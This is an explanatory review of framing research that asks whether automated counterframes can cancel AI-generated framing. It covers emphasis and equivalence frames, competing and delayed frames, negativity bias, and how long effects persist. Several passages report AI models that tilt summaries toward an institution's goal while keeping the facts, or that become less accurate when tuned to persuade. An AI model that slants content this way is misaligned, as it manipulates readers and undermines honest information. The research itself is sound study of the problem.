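# Can AI counterframing neutralize AI-generated framing at scale?

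## What frames and counterframes are, and what neutralizing one would mean

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others in people's judgment. For example, one newspaper might cover a new factory by focusing on jobs, while another focuses on its effect on the river. Both reports can be accurate and still leave their readers with different opinions of the factory. A counterframe is a later presentation of the issue that pulls opinion back the other way. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write both frames and counterframes in seconds and at very little cost. Automated counterframes might therefore cancel automated frames across a whole population, or the side that speaks first might keep an advantage.

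### The rally, and two kinds of frame

The standard example of framing comes from *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997), in which participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a free-speech issue and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan, and a second experiment with a simulated electronic news service gave the same result.

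The researchers also found that the stories changed how important people thought public order was. Free speech and public order came to mind about equally easily whichever story people had seen. If that holds generally, a reply has to change how much importance viewers give each consideration. Merely reminding them of the other consideration will do little, because they already have it in mind.

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes emphasis frames from equivalence frames (Druckman writes "equivalency"). The rally stories are emphasis frames because each directs attention to a different consideration that could reasonably bear on the question. An equivalence frame puts the same fact in different words, such as 5% unemployment or 95% employment. The best-known example is a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman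 about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise no one, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same two programs described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the second, and 78% chose the gamble.

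The obvious remedy for an equivalence frame is to print both wordings side by side so the reader can see that they describe the same quantity. The rally frames have no similar remedy, because "speech is at stake" and "people could get hurt" are different statements. Most political framing is like the rally example, and so is most of the AI-written framing that researchers have tested.

### What makes a reply a counterframe

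In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman use "counterframe" only for a frame that supports the opposite position to an earlier frame that had an effect.

Competitive framing occurs whenever opposing frames meet, and counterframing is the kind in which one frame comes after the other. A news report that quotes both the civil-liberties lawyer and the police chief presents their frames together, so it is competitive framing but contains no counterframe. The timing matters because opposing frames of similar strength often cancel out when people see them together.

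Because a counterframe must favor the opposite position, a frame that only changes people's reasons doesn't qualify. Druckman describes research in which white Americans read about affirmative action either as an undeserved advantage or as reverse discrimination. They opposed the policy under both frames, but racial attitudes drove their answers under one and a sense of personal or group threat drove them under the other. Replying to one of these frames with the other would therefore not be counterframing.

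If the public-safety story changed nobody's opinion, a free-speech story a week later has no effect to undo. An experiment on counterframing therefore has to show that the first frame shifted opinions before it can measure how far the counterframe moves them back.

### Other kinds of counter-message

Several other messages also push back against persuasion, and much of the research on automated replies concerns these and not counterframes.

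A factual correction, or debunking, rebuts a specific claim after people have seen it. If the public-safety story reported three injuries at the last rally and there were none, a correction would give the true number. It doesn't have to address whether the rally should go ahead.

A warning addresses the source or technique of a message rather than the issue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that language models "may present information in a biased or selective way" and a more specific version that also said which side the model was instructed to argue. Neither version included arguments about the topic.

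A prebunk reaches people before the persuasion does. The usual method is inoculation, which *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes as a "weakened dose" that combines a warning that someone will try to mislead you with a refutation in advance. For the rally, this might mean warning people that officials sometimes exaggerate the risk of disorder to keep unpopular groups off the streets, and explaining why they should discount the claim. In practice, the line between inoculation and a simple warning is blurry. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, distinguish the two by whether the text includes an explanation. Their inoculation text explained why AI output can be misleading, while their disclaimer only stated that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

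Counterspeech is a direct public reply to a harmful post. According to *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), the most common definition is non-aggressive text that uses credible evidence, factual arguments and alternative viewpoints, and several researchers add that it exists only in response to hate speech. It aims to discourage such speech as well as to change minds. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) notes that the related term "counter-narrative" can also cover responses to propaganda or public information in general, which brings it closer to counterframing. For example, a calm reply to a Klan supporter's post is counterspeech, while a reply to a city council press release that emphasizes safety is a counterframe if the press release has influenced anyone. Counterspeech and counterframing differ enough in audience and aim that success at one is weak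 evidence of success at the other.

### Why a fact-check is not enough

A frame can consist entirely of true statements, in which case a factual correction can't replace a counterframe. Correction is still the most tempting substitute, because it has a clear standard of success and machines can do parts of it.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested how language models produce such frames. Each of their 160 scenarios supplied six facts, stipulated as true, three in favor of a decision and three against. Twelve model configurations summarized the facts twice, once as neutral decision support and once on behalf of an institution that wanted, for instance, higher enrollment. The goal hardly changed which facts appeared. For GPT-5.4 the balance between favorable and adverse facts included did not move at all. Favorable facts tended to come earlier, though, and the wording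 tilted. A judge model scored each passage +1 if its language favored the institution's goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal, and the average score rose by between 0.15 and 0.30 depending on the model. Calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" is the sort of thing that counts. A fact-checker would pass both versions. (The benchmark scores texts and not readers, so it leaves open how much opinion such a tilt would move.)

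Some frames fall between a false claim and an honest difference of emphasis. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a headline saying that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that US health authorities were investigating. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) points out that the headline was technically not false, but it implied that the vaccination had caused the death when the death had only followed it. The story became the most shared on Facebook that quarter, and researchers estimate that it harmed attitudes to vaccination far more than misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged. *RCMN* (2026), a classification of misleading content, calls this "unsupported inference", a category that applies even when every underlying statement is accurate.

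A checker can still test the vaccine headline, because evidence can support or undermine the causal claim it implies. The rally example has no comparable claim to test. If the risk of disorder and the right to speak are both real, how much each should count is partly a question of values, which data alone can't settle. A critic can only respond with another argument, and the original side can make a reasonable argument in return.

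### What counts as AI-generated framing

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experiments on AI persuasion usually measure people's agreement with a statement before and after they read a fixed text or have a multi-turn conversation with a model. In a conversation, the model can answer objections as they come up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest tests of this kind, with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. They found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Persuasive chat therefore mixes framing with false claims, and the measured change in agreement does not show how much each contributed.

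One-sided articles and posts are simpler. Spearing and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for trickle-down economics and, after some editing, used the result as a 529-word article. AI can also introduce a slant that no one asked for. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had people in Britain write paragraphs of political opinion and then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. Readers judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 0–100 scale and 7.8 points more confident. The writers had changed the AI text only 23% of the time. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that someone floods social media with generated posts, which could reach far more people than conversations do.

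Summaries are the least conspicuous form of AI-generated framing. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) placed AI summaries on mock search pages about disputed health topics. Readers' attitudes moved toward whichever side the summary stressed, benefits or harms. The evidence that summaries add slant is mixed. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models tested changed the framing of their source in about 15% of cases, but for product reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries reduced political bias overall, but that 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets came out leaning right and only 1% leaning left. Neutral articles from left-leaning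 outlets showed a similar tilt to the left.

### Measuring a shift

Suppose a town asks residents how strongly they support letting the rally go ahead, from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented. Support averages 50 among residents who have seen no story, 40 among those who have seen the public-safety story, and 47 among those who have seen that story and later a free-speech reply. The frame lowers support by 10 points, and the reply restores 7 of them, leaving a residual effect of 3 points.

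Not every study uses a 0–100 scale, so researchers also express shifts in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around their average. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If answers in the town have a standard deviation of 25, the frame's effect is *d* = 10/25 = 0.4 and the residual is 3/25 = 0.12. If the standard deviation were 20, the same 10 points would be *d* = 0.5. A larger *d* can therefore reflect an audience whose answers vary less, as well as a stronger message.

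In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read summaries of two episodes in American history. Compared with Wikipedia's summaries, factually accurate AI summaries with a liberal framing moved opinion 0.21 points in the liberal direction on a scale from 1 to 5 (*d* = 0.28), or about 5% of the scale's four-point range.

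### Three tests of neutralization

The least demanding test is whether the average returns to what it would have been with no frame, which in the town is 50. Failing to detect a difference from 50 doesn't show that it has, because a study with a small sample can easily miss a remaining difference of 3 points.

Whether a frame has been neutralized also depends on what counts as "no frame." Xu and colleagues compared their readers with people who saw no AI summary. Spearing and colleagues gave their control group an unrelated article about a retiring radio host. Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia text as a baseline, which has some framing of its own. Outside the laboratory, everyone has already been exposed to years of other frames, so the baseline can only be the absence of the particular frame being studied. Neutralization measures only whether that frame's effect was cancelled, and a return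 to the baseline is not necessarily an improvement. Druckman notes that to call an influence manipulative, one must know what people would have preferred under better conditions, which is often impossible to determine. He concludes that citizens mostly use frames in a reasoned way. A resident who had never thought about crowd safety, and now does, may have good grounds for staying at 40.

A harder test requires each person, as well as the average, to return to where they would have been without either message. Suppose two residents would both have answered 50. The public-safety story lowers both to 40. The reply then raises one to 70 but irritates the other, who drops to 30. Their average is 50 again, but each is 20 points from the answer they would have given.

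No experiment can observe the same person both with and without a frame, so researchers have to look for this indirectly, by comparing subgroups or the spread of answers. Shu and colleagues' results suggest that the problem matters in practice. Their liberal framing moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 of a point, while their conservative framing clearly moved only conservatives, by 0.17. Nobody in the study read one framing and then the other, but if the effects added up, a conservative reply to a liberal summary would return conservative readers almost exactly to where they started and leave liberal readers about where the liberal summary had put them.

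Under the most demanding test, the result must last and hold for everyone exposed to the frame, including people who never see the reply. A reply's reach therefore limits its effect on the population, however well it works on those who see it. Research on false claims suggests that both conditions may be hard to meet. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports that fact-checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation. Those they do reach may still rely on the false claim to some extent even after a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. That finding concerns facts, where a correction can at least point to an error.

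## Opposing frames seen together

A reply has its best chance when readers see it beside the frame it answers, because everyone who reads the frame also reads the reply, before their opinions have settled. Reporters create this situation when they quote both sides, and a platform would create it by printing an automated reply directly under each AI-written post. Such a reply isn't strictly a counterframe, but it shows how far opposing arguments can offset each other when there is no delay between them. People wrote the frames in the experiments below, so the results concern opposing frames in general rather than AI-generated ones.

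### How two frames can cancel

In *Framing Theory* (2007), Chong and Druckman divide the effect of a frame into steps. A consideration has to be in a person's memory and come to mind when the person thinks about the issue. The person may then judge whether it is relevant and convincing enough to count. On an unfamiliar subject, such as a zoning proposal, a frame can supply a consideration that is new to the reader. Viewers of the Klan rally stories already had both considerations in mind, so the stories mainly changed how much weight viewers gave each.

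When opposing frames appear on the same page, the reader must decide how much weight to give each argument. Chong and Druckman argue that disagreement encourages this kind of comparison. Someone who hears only one argument may accept it without much thought. When readers do compare, the outcome depends on their own values and on how persuasive each argument seems, which researchers call frame strength.

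Chong and Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is how good the proposal looks on one consideration, and each *w* is the weight of that consideration, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a resident of the town in the earlier example would rate the rally at 80 if only free speech mattered and at 20 if only public safety mattered. With equal weights, the rating is 50. If the public-safety story doubles the weight of safety relative to speech, the weights become one-third for speech and two-thirds for safety, and the rating falls to 40. If a free-speech argument on the same page also doubles the relative weight of speech, the weights are equal again and the rating returns to 50.

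A neighbor who cares three times as much about speech as about safety would start at 65. The safety argument alone would lower her to 56, and both arguments together would return her to 65. After reading both sides, the two residents would disagree exactly as much as before, so opposing frames can cancel without bringing people's opinions closer together.

This result depends on the two arguments being equally strong for each resident. If the free-speech argument made speech only a quarter more important, the first resident would end at about 43. The effect could also differ between residents. If two residents started at 50 and both read the safety story, a free-speech argument that quadrupled the importance of speech for one and did nothing for the other would leave them at 60 and 40. Their average would still be 50, but neither would be back where they began.

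### When both sides are strong

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued that opposing frames cancel each other out. They objected that most framing experiments showed people only one side of an issue, while in real politics the other side answers. So they surveyed Americans using arguments from both sides and varied which arguments each respondent heard.

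One experiment asked whether a group with extreme views should be allowed to hold a public rally. Support was 85% when the question began with the importance of free speech and 45% when it began with the risk of violence. The other experiment presented government spending on the poor either as a way to give poor people a chance to get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes.

Among respondents who heard both arguments before answering, the effect of the individual frames largely disappeared, and people tended to take the side that matched their existing values. Someone who put freedom above order could recognize the free-speech position as their own, even though the question also mentioned violence. A person who heard only about violence had to think of that position unaided.

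Sniderman and Theriault read this as good news for democracy, and it is also the most encouraging early result for anyone who hopes to neutralize frames by answering them. But opposing frames could meet the standard for the average without meeting the one for individuals. The average can return to its unframed level while people's answers become more closely tied to their values than they would have been without any framing. Supporters and opponents of the rally would then both hold their positions more firmly. Even if one thinks that answers in line with people's values are better, this would not return each person to where they would have been without either message.

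Both issues also had a familiar and powerful argument on each side. Most Americans see both free speech and the danger of violence as good reasons. The experiments therefore couldn't show what happens when one side has a much better argument than the other.

### When one frame is stronger

Chong and Druckman studied opposing frames of unequal strength in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They ran experiments with college students and other adults on two issues, a proposal to manage urban growth and an extremist group's request to hold a rally. Before the main experiments, they had other people rate how persuasive various arguments were. Calling a frame "strong" only because it had won would explain nothing, but these ratings let them predict which side would win before anyone read the competing frames.

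The strong argument for the urban growth plan was that it would preserve open space, and the strong argument against it was that it would impose economic costs, such as higher housing prices. The weak argument for the plan was that denser development builds a sense of community, and the weak argument against it was that ordinary voters lack the knowledge to decide such a technical question. Participants read different combinations of these arguments, some of them more than once, and then gave their opinion of the plan. A control group gave its opinion without reading any of the arguments.

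The strong frames moved opinion when participants read them alone, and the weak ones did little. When participants read two opposing strong frames, the effects roughly canceled, as Sniderman and Theriault had found. When they read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, opinion moved toward the strong frame, even if they read the weak frame twice and the strong frame only once.

That last result goes against a natural intuition about automated replies, which is that volume can make up for quality. In the weighted sum, repetition helps only if each encounter makes the consideration seem more important. If readers find an argument unconvincing, a second copy gives them little reason to change the weight. A system that posted two feeble replies to every persuasive frame would not, on this evidence, even the score. (Two exposures in one sitting are a long way from hundreds over a month, and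 repetition over time raises separate questions.)

Chong and Druckman stress that a frame can be strong because it appeals to a popular value, a fear or a trusted source, so a high rating for strength doesn't mean that an argument is logically better. A careful reply that no one finds compelling counts as weak, and a counterframing system that aimed only for accuracy and balance could therefore lose to a less scrupulous opponent. Ratings also depend on who gives them, so a frame that is strong in one town may be weak in another.

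Together, the two strong frames returned average opinion close enough to its unframed level that the experiment detected no clear difference. How much this establishes depends on the number of people in each group. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a residual effect of *d* = 0.12, the 3 points left over in the town example. Laboratory experiments that compare many combinations of frames rarely have groups that large. They can show that two strong frames together move opinion much less than either one alone, but they could easily miss a small remaining effect.

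### What competition does across many experiments

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing with 64,083 participants. Frames had an average effect of *d* = 0.41 on attitudes, but the average was 0.18 in experiments where participants also saw a competing frame. The effect on behavior was 0.11, which Amsalem and Zoizner call negligible. They conclude that politicians and other elites can influence citizens through framing, but only within limits.

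In the town, where answers have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.41 would be about 10 points and an effect of 0.18 would be 4.5 points. Competition is therefore associated with weaker framing effects, but on average it doesn't eliminate them. One likely reason is that the opposing frames are unequal in strength. If researchers don't match them for persuasiveness before pairing them, one will usually be more persuasive, and opinion will shift toward it.

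Although 0.18 is 44% of 0.41, this doesn't show that competition removes 56% of a frame's effect. That calculation would be valid within a single experiment that had one group with no frame, one with the first frame alone and one with both. In the town, for example, 3 of the frame's 10 points remain, so the reply removed 70% of its effect.

The two averages in the meta-analysis come from different sets of experiments. The studies with competition may have used other issues, other participants or more persuasive frames. If researchers who study competition tend to choose issues on which people already have firm views, their frames would have had smaller effects even without an opponent, and the 56% figure would overstate the opposing frame's effect. The figure would understate that effect if they tended to choose especially powerful frames.

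Framing experiments also differ in what they compare. Nelson and colleagues compared viewers of one rally story with viewers of the other, so their result measures the difference between two frames. Other experiments compare a frame with no frame, which usually produces a smaller difference. An average that mixes the two can't serve as the baseline for a removal rate.

An average of 0.18 also doesn't show that a remainder of about that size is typical, because the average would be the same if half the experiments found complete cancellation and half found an effect of 0.36. Someone planning to answer AI-written frames would want to know whether to expect complete cancellation or a remaining effect. The experiments on frame strength suggest that this depends heavily on whether the available reply is as persuasive as the frame.

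Frames have a small effect on behavior, so a frame that changes what people tell a researcher may hardly change what they do. In that case, a counterframe has less to undo. But a counterframe is also a frame, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to change behavior more than the original did.

### When the frame to be undone is negative

Readers take in one frame before the other even on a single page, and the order can matter when one is negative. Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017) tested this with equivalence frames in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*. They chose these frames to isolate the effect of negativity. A free-speech argument and a public-safety argument wouldn't allow this because they differ in content as well as tone.

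Participants read about the governor of an unnamed state who was running against an opponent. When the governor took office, budget cuts were expected to affect 10,000 jobs. Half the participants read that 40% of those jobs had been saved under the governor, and half read that 60% had been lost. Everyone then rated the two candidates on three 100-point scales, which the researchers combined into one measure of preference for the governor. A few minutes after reading the first description, participants were given "additional information", which was only the same fact in the opposite wording, and they rated the candidates again.

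The researchers registered their method and analysis in advance, recruited 1,257 Democrats, Republicans and independents who leaned toward one of the parties, and analyzed 1,212 of them. Their main comparison used the people who learned nothing about the candidates' parties. Those who went from "saved" to "lost" moved 19.96 points against the governor, while those who went from "lost" to "saved" moved 12.17 points in the governor's favor, about 60% as far. If people had simply followed the wording in front of them, each group would have ended where the other began, and the two movements would have been the same size.

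One group moved further than the other by *d* = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.66). The similar figure in the meta-analysis, 0.41, instead measures how far a frame moves opinion.

Party labels didn't change the pattern. Other participants learned either that the governor and the opponent came from opposing parties or that both came from the same one. People strongly preferred a governor from their own party, but the negative wording remained harder to undo whether or not the governor shared their party. Boydstun and colleagues think that people mentally label an issue when they first meet it, and that a negative label is harder to replace. In earlier work on the disease problem, two of them had found that people had more trouble switching from lives lost to lives saved than the reverse.

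In the governor experiment, the negative figure was always 60% and the positive figure always 40%, so the negative wording also had the larger number. That difference in size could explain some of the negative wording's advantage, although the earlier findings on the disease problem suggest that negativity matters in its own right.

Renaming a proposal probably won't reduce the negativity bias. *Sticky Frames and What's in a Name* reports two experiments in which the bias shrank when the second message was about a different object, but not when it was about the same object under a new name. On this evidence, if a city relaunched an unpopular bus plan under a new name, the earlier negative framing would still affect how people saw it.

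Many attacks are negative, which makes them harder to counter. If an automated post says that a policy destroyed 60% of the threatened jobs, an equally prominent reply that it saved the other 40% may shift opinion less than a negative reply to a positive post would. If so, answering each attack with one reply would not fully offset the attacks.

The experiment doesn't support a general advantage for whoever speaks first, however. A positive first frame was easier to overturn than a negative one, so a politician who opened with good news and met a negative reply did worse than when the order was reversed. It also doesn't show how much of a negative frame's effect survives, because Boydstun and colleagues had no group that rated the candidates without reading either description. A gain of 12 points could therefore be a complete recovery, a partial one or an overshoot.

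Defenders of a policy or an event may also have more options than the experiment allowed. The opposite of "60% lost" is "40% saved", which is necessarily positive, but with emphasis frames a defender can answer one danger with another. For example, someone who wants the rally to go ahead can respond to the risk of violence by warning that a city able to ban one group can ban any group. It is not known whether such a negative reply would avoid the disadvantage, because the experiment paired each wording only with its opposite.

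Boydstun and colleagues expect the pattern when the issue is preventing a loss, such as the loss of jobs or lives, but not when it is a program meant to create something new. They also don't expect it in people over 50, because attention to negative information changes with age. They suspect that a familiar, well-liked politician from the voter's own party would be harder to damage than an invented governor.

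The results also bear on the test of individual recovery. In the group that moved from positive to negative wording, the average shift was about 20 points, but the standard deviation was almost 24. Some people shifted a great deal, while others barely shifted or shifted the opposite way. A reply calibrated to reverse the average shift would have been too strong for some and too weak for others.

### What people have already heard

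The governor was fictional, so nobody had a prior opinion of him. People may already have opinions on real issues, which affects what an experiment on opposing frames can show. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012), Druckman and Thomas Leeper call exposure before the experiment "pretreatment". They controlled this exposure in one study and examined naturally occurring exposure in another, and in both they showed that pretreatment can change the result.

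If the town's newspaper spent last month covering the danger of violence at the rally, residents who read nothing in an experiment now might average 42, down from the 50 they would have averaged a month ago. The public-safety story would lower this only to 40, because most of its readers already know the argument. The researcher would record a 2-point effect and might conclude that framing is weak here. If another group read the safety story together with a free-speech argument and averaged 42, the researcher would record complete neutralization, even though the newspaper's 8-point effect remains in the baseline.

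Earlier exposure to both sides can also make frames appear to cancel when neither had any effect. On a subject as familiar as abortion or gun control, people may have heard every argument so often that no frame moves them, alone or in combination. The group that reads both frames will then match the group that reads neither. To rule this out, an experiment needs groups that read each frame alone. The free-speech and violence versions of Sniderman and Theriault's rally question produced answers 40 points apart, which shows that the framing had an effect. Chong and Druckman's strong frames also moved opinion when nothing opposed them.

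Druckman and Leeper also suggest that the public may contain two kinds of people, those who react to each new message and those who keep the view they already have. If so, an average that returns to its baseline best describes the first kind. If last month's coverage persuaded a resident of the second kind, she would stay persuaded after reading both sides, and the experiment would count her among the people the new frame failed to move.

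## Opposing frames seen days or weeks apart

Outside experiments, people usually see a reply some time after the frame it answers. Someone who reads a slanted post on Monday may not see an answer until the weekend, if ever. Two equally strong frames roughly cancel when people read them side by side, but the same frames read days or weeks apart can leave opinion well above or below where it would be without either frame. The result depends on what readers retain of the first frame and what else they read in the meantime.

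### Two ways of arriving at an opinion

In online processing (the term has nothing to do with the internet), people form an overall judgment as they read and adjust it with each new message. They may later forget the arguments but keep the judgment. In memory-based processing, people form a judgment only when someone asks for one, using whatever they can recall. Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995), in *The Responsive Voter*, found strong support for the online model in how citizens evaluate candidates. The finding may not fully apply to policy issues, such as a zoning bill, because people may be less inclined to keep a running judgment of a policy than of a candidate.

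The resident in the earlier example starts at 50, and would rate the rally at 80 if only free speech mattered and at 20 if only safety did. She reads the public-safety story today and the free-speech reply in two weeks, and a pollster calls on the evening she reads the reply. If she relies on memory, the speech argument is fresh and doubles the weight of speech, while the safety argument has faded and raises the weight of safety by only a fifth. Her rating is then 57.5, although reading both arguments together would have left it at 50. This is a recency effect, in which the latest message has the most influence.

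If she processes online, she settled on 40 after the safety story and still holds that view when the reply arrives. In a plain running tally, she would lose 10 points and then regain them, and the order of the messages wouldn't matter. The first message dominates, an effect called primacy, only if her existing judgment also makes the reply less convincing. She might be certain of her view by now, or quick to find fault with anything that contradicts it. If the reply has only 40% of its normal effect on her, she ends at 44. Still, Lodge and colleagues concluded that citizens who process online are responsive to campaign information.

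### What a gap does

Chong and Druckman compared the two kinds of processing in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). The paper reports one experiment on the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, and one on limiting urban sprawl. Some participants read a frame for or against the policy, then read another, often opposing, frame days or weeks later. Others read opposing frames together. In the sprawl experiment, the frame for limits was about preserving open space, and the frame against them was about higher housing costs.

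In Chong and Druckman's studies, opposing frames offset each other when people read them together. When time passed between the frames, most people gave more weight to the latest one, so those who read about open space and later about housing costs came to oppose limits on sprawl. This recency effect was weaker for the Patriot Act. It also depended on how people processed the frames, since those who had formed strong opinions when they read the first frame mostly kept them. Chong and Druckman used instructions to encourage one processing style or the other in the Patriot Act study, and a questionnaire to measure how readily people form opinions in the sprawl study.

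In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) repeated this design on health care and included a control group that read nothing about the subject. The 547 participants, students and other adults, took part in four weekly sessions. The favorable frame presented universal government insurance as an answer to inequality in health care, and the unfavorable one stressed its cost. In a pretest, people had rated the two frames about equally effective. Participants read two articles with one frame in the first session and two with the opposing frame in the last, and rated their support for universal coverage on a 7-point scale both times.

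Some participants read only unrelated articles in the two sessions between the opposing frames. Those who began with the inequality frame averaged 5.43 in the first session and 4.47 three weeks later, after reading the cost frame. Those who began with the cost frame went from 3.75 to 5.35. The control group barely changed, from 4.90 to 4.95. Another group read one article from each side in the first session and stayed close to the control group, at 4.88 and then 4.98.

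The later frame therefore pushed average opinion past that of the control group, which saw no frame. Support ended 0.48 points below the control group in one case and 0.40 points above it in the other. A researcher who measured only how far the reply moved people would mistake both overshoots for successes.

The earlier frame still had some influence. Across the three groups that read the cost frame in the first session, support averaged about 1.24 points below the control group. People who read that frame last ended 0.48 points below. For the inequality frame, the corresponding figures are 0.64 and 0.40 points above the control group. These comparisons are rough because each group had only about 50 people.

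Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese (2013) also found, in a larger experiment with 1,324 participants, that when people saw competing news frames over time, the latest had the strongest effect on their opinions. Repeating a frame didn't consistently strengthen its effect, although it could when the second exposure came soon after the first. People who knew more about politics were less swayed by the latest frame and more affected by repetition. A late reply may therefore work better on people who know little about politics.

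### When people choose what to read

Participants in most of these experiments read what the researcher gives them and little else on the subject. Druckman and colleagues let some of their participants choose what to read. In the second and third sessions, these people had 15 minutes to browse a website with 35 articles, whose titles made the topic and the frame clear. Four articles used the frame they had read in the first session and four used the opposing one. The rest covered other aspects of health care, other political issues or subjects such as college sports. Participants could also read nothing. Another group had no choice and read four more articles with the original frame in each of those sessions.

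| Reading in the second and third sessions | Inequality frame first, cost frame last | Cost frame first, inequality frame last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about health care | 5.43 → 4.47 | 3.75 → 5.35 |
| More articles with the first frame | 5.63 → 5.40 | 3.50 → 3.82 |
| Articles of their own choice | 5.56 → 5.19 | 3.74 → 3.95 |

*Average support for universal coverage in the first and last sessions, from 1 to 7. The control group averaged 4.90 and 4.95.*

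The recency effect disappeared both when people read more of the first frame and when they chose what to read. The effect of choice is more surprising, because the website offered equal numbers of articles for each side. In each session, people who had started with the inequality frame read about one more article for universal coverage than against it. People who had started with the cost frame leaned the other way, by a slightly smaller margin. Those who had started with both frames, or neither, chose evenly between the two sides.

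Participants who browsed or read repeated articles after first seeing only one side also became more certain of their opinions, by around a point on the researchers' scale. They rated the final articles as less effective than the control group did. Certainty rose by a similar amount among people who had seen both sides at the start, even though their opinions didn't change, so reading about an issue seems to make people more certain of whatever they already think.

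The evidence for primacy is weaker when the inequality frame came first than when the cost frame did. People who started with the cost frame and chose their own reading ended a full point below the control group, so the later frame had hardly moved them. Those who started with the inequality frame ended only 0.24 points above the control group, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The later frame may have brought their average nearly back to its unframed level.

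A small study in the same article suggests that an early lead can last much longer than three weeks. Forty-eight eligible voters in Illinois saw a mock-up of one congressional candidate's website in May 2010 and answered another survey in October. Of those who had seen the Republican's site, 68% later looked for information about him, compared with 9% of those who had seen the Democrat's. Voters who had looked up the candidate whose site they had seen changed their voting intentions less than voters who hadn't. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to look for information, so people with steadier preferences may have been more likely to do so.

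Other evidence suggests that one-sided searching is less automatic. In a 2017 experiment on marijuana legalization, researchers assigned participants to read an article from Fox News, one from MSNBC or one about grocery shopping. A week later, participants chose among the same three kinds of article. The first article had no significant influence on that choice, and only about a third of participants picked the same outlet again. Health care was unusually prominent in the winter of 2010–11, and Druckman and colleagues expect less one-sided searching on issues that people care less about.

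### What this means for a feed

People on social media can usually choose what they read. Someone who has read a post about the cost of health reform can click on more of the same, and a ranking system that learns from clicks may then show them still more. This combines choice with repetition, and in the health care experiment either one alone was enough to preserve most of the cost frame's effect. By the time an automated reply arrives a week later, readers may be more certain of their view and less willing to credit the other side. For an obscure issue, experiments that gave participants no choice of what to read are probably the better guide, because few people will look for more on the subject and readers will have partly forgotten the first frame when the reply arrives.

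The people who saw both frames at the start went on to read both sides evenly, and their opinions didn't drift. An early reply, shown beside the original post, might therefore cancel the frame that day and prevent the one-sided reading that would otherwise follow. Machines can reply quickly, but a reply that readers scroll past won't have either effect.

### How quickly a frame fades

A late reply has less to undo if the frame's effect has already faded. Early studies differed on how quickly this fading happens. In one, the effect of cynical news coverage of the European Union almost disappeared within a week. In another, a news story's effect on support for regulating hog farms was as large after three weeks as on the first day.

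*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) combined 18 experiments in which people answered the same questions a second time about ten days later, without seeing the original message again. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained. Larger effects didn't last better than smaller ones.

The type of message seemed to matter more. Coppock expected messages that change how much weight people give a familiar consideration to lose their effect sooner than messages that give people new information. He sorted the experiments by how well he thought their effects would last. At the follow-up, 18% of the initial effect remained in the group he expected to last least, 34% in the middle group and 58% in the group he expected to last most. Presenting gun control as a matter of public safety or of individual rights had a large immediate effect, but none of it remained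 at the follow-up. Research findings about capital punishment kept 93% of their effect.

This pattern fits his theory, but he had preregistered his predictions for only ten of the 18 experiments. He predicted strong persistence for a repeat of Chong and Druckman's Patriot Act experiment partly because he knew the original effects had lasted ten days. In his version, 61% of the effect remained. If the theory is right, frames and replies made of unfamiliar facts will outlast those that only shift emphasis.

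Coppock notes that even a perfectly persistent average effect wouldn't mean that any individual's change of opinion had lasted, because half the participants could change their opinions immediately and then change back, while the other half changed theirs only later.

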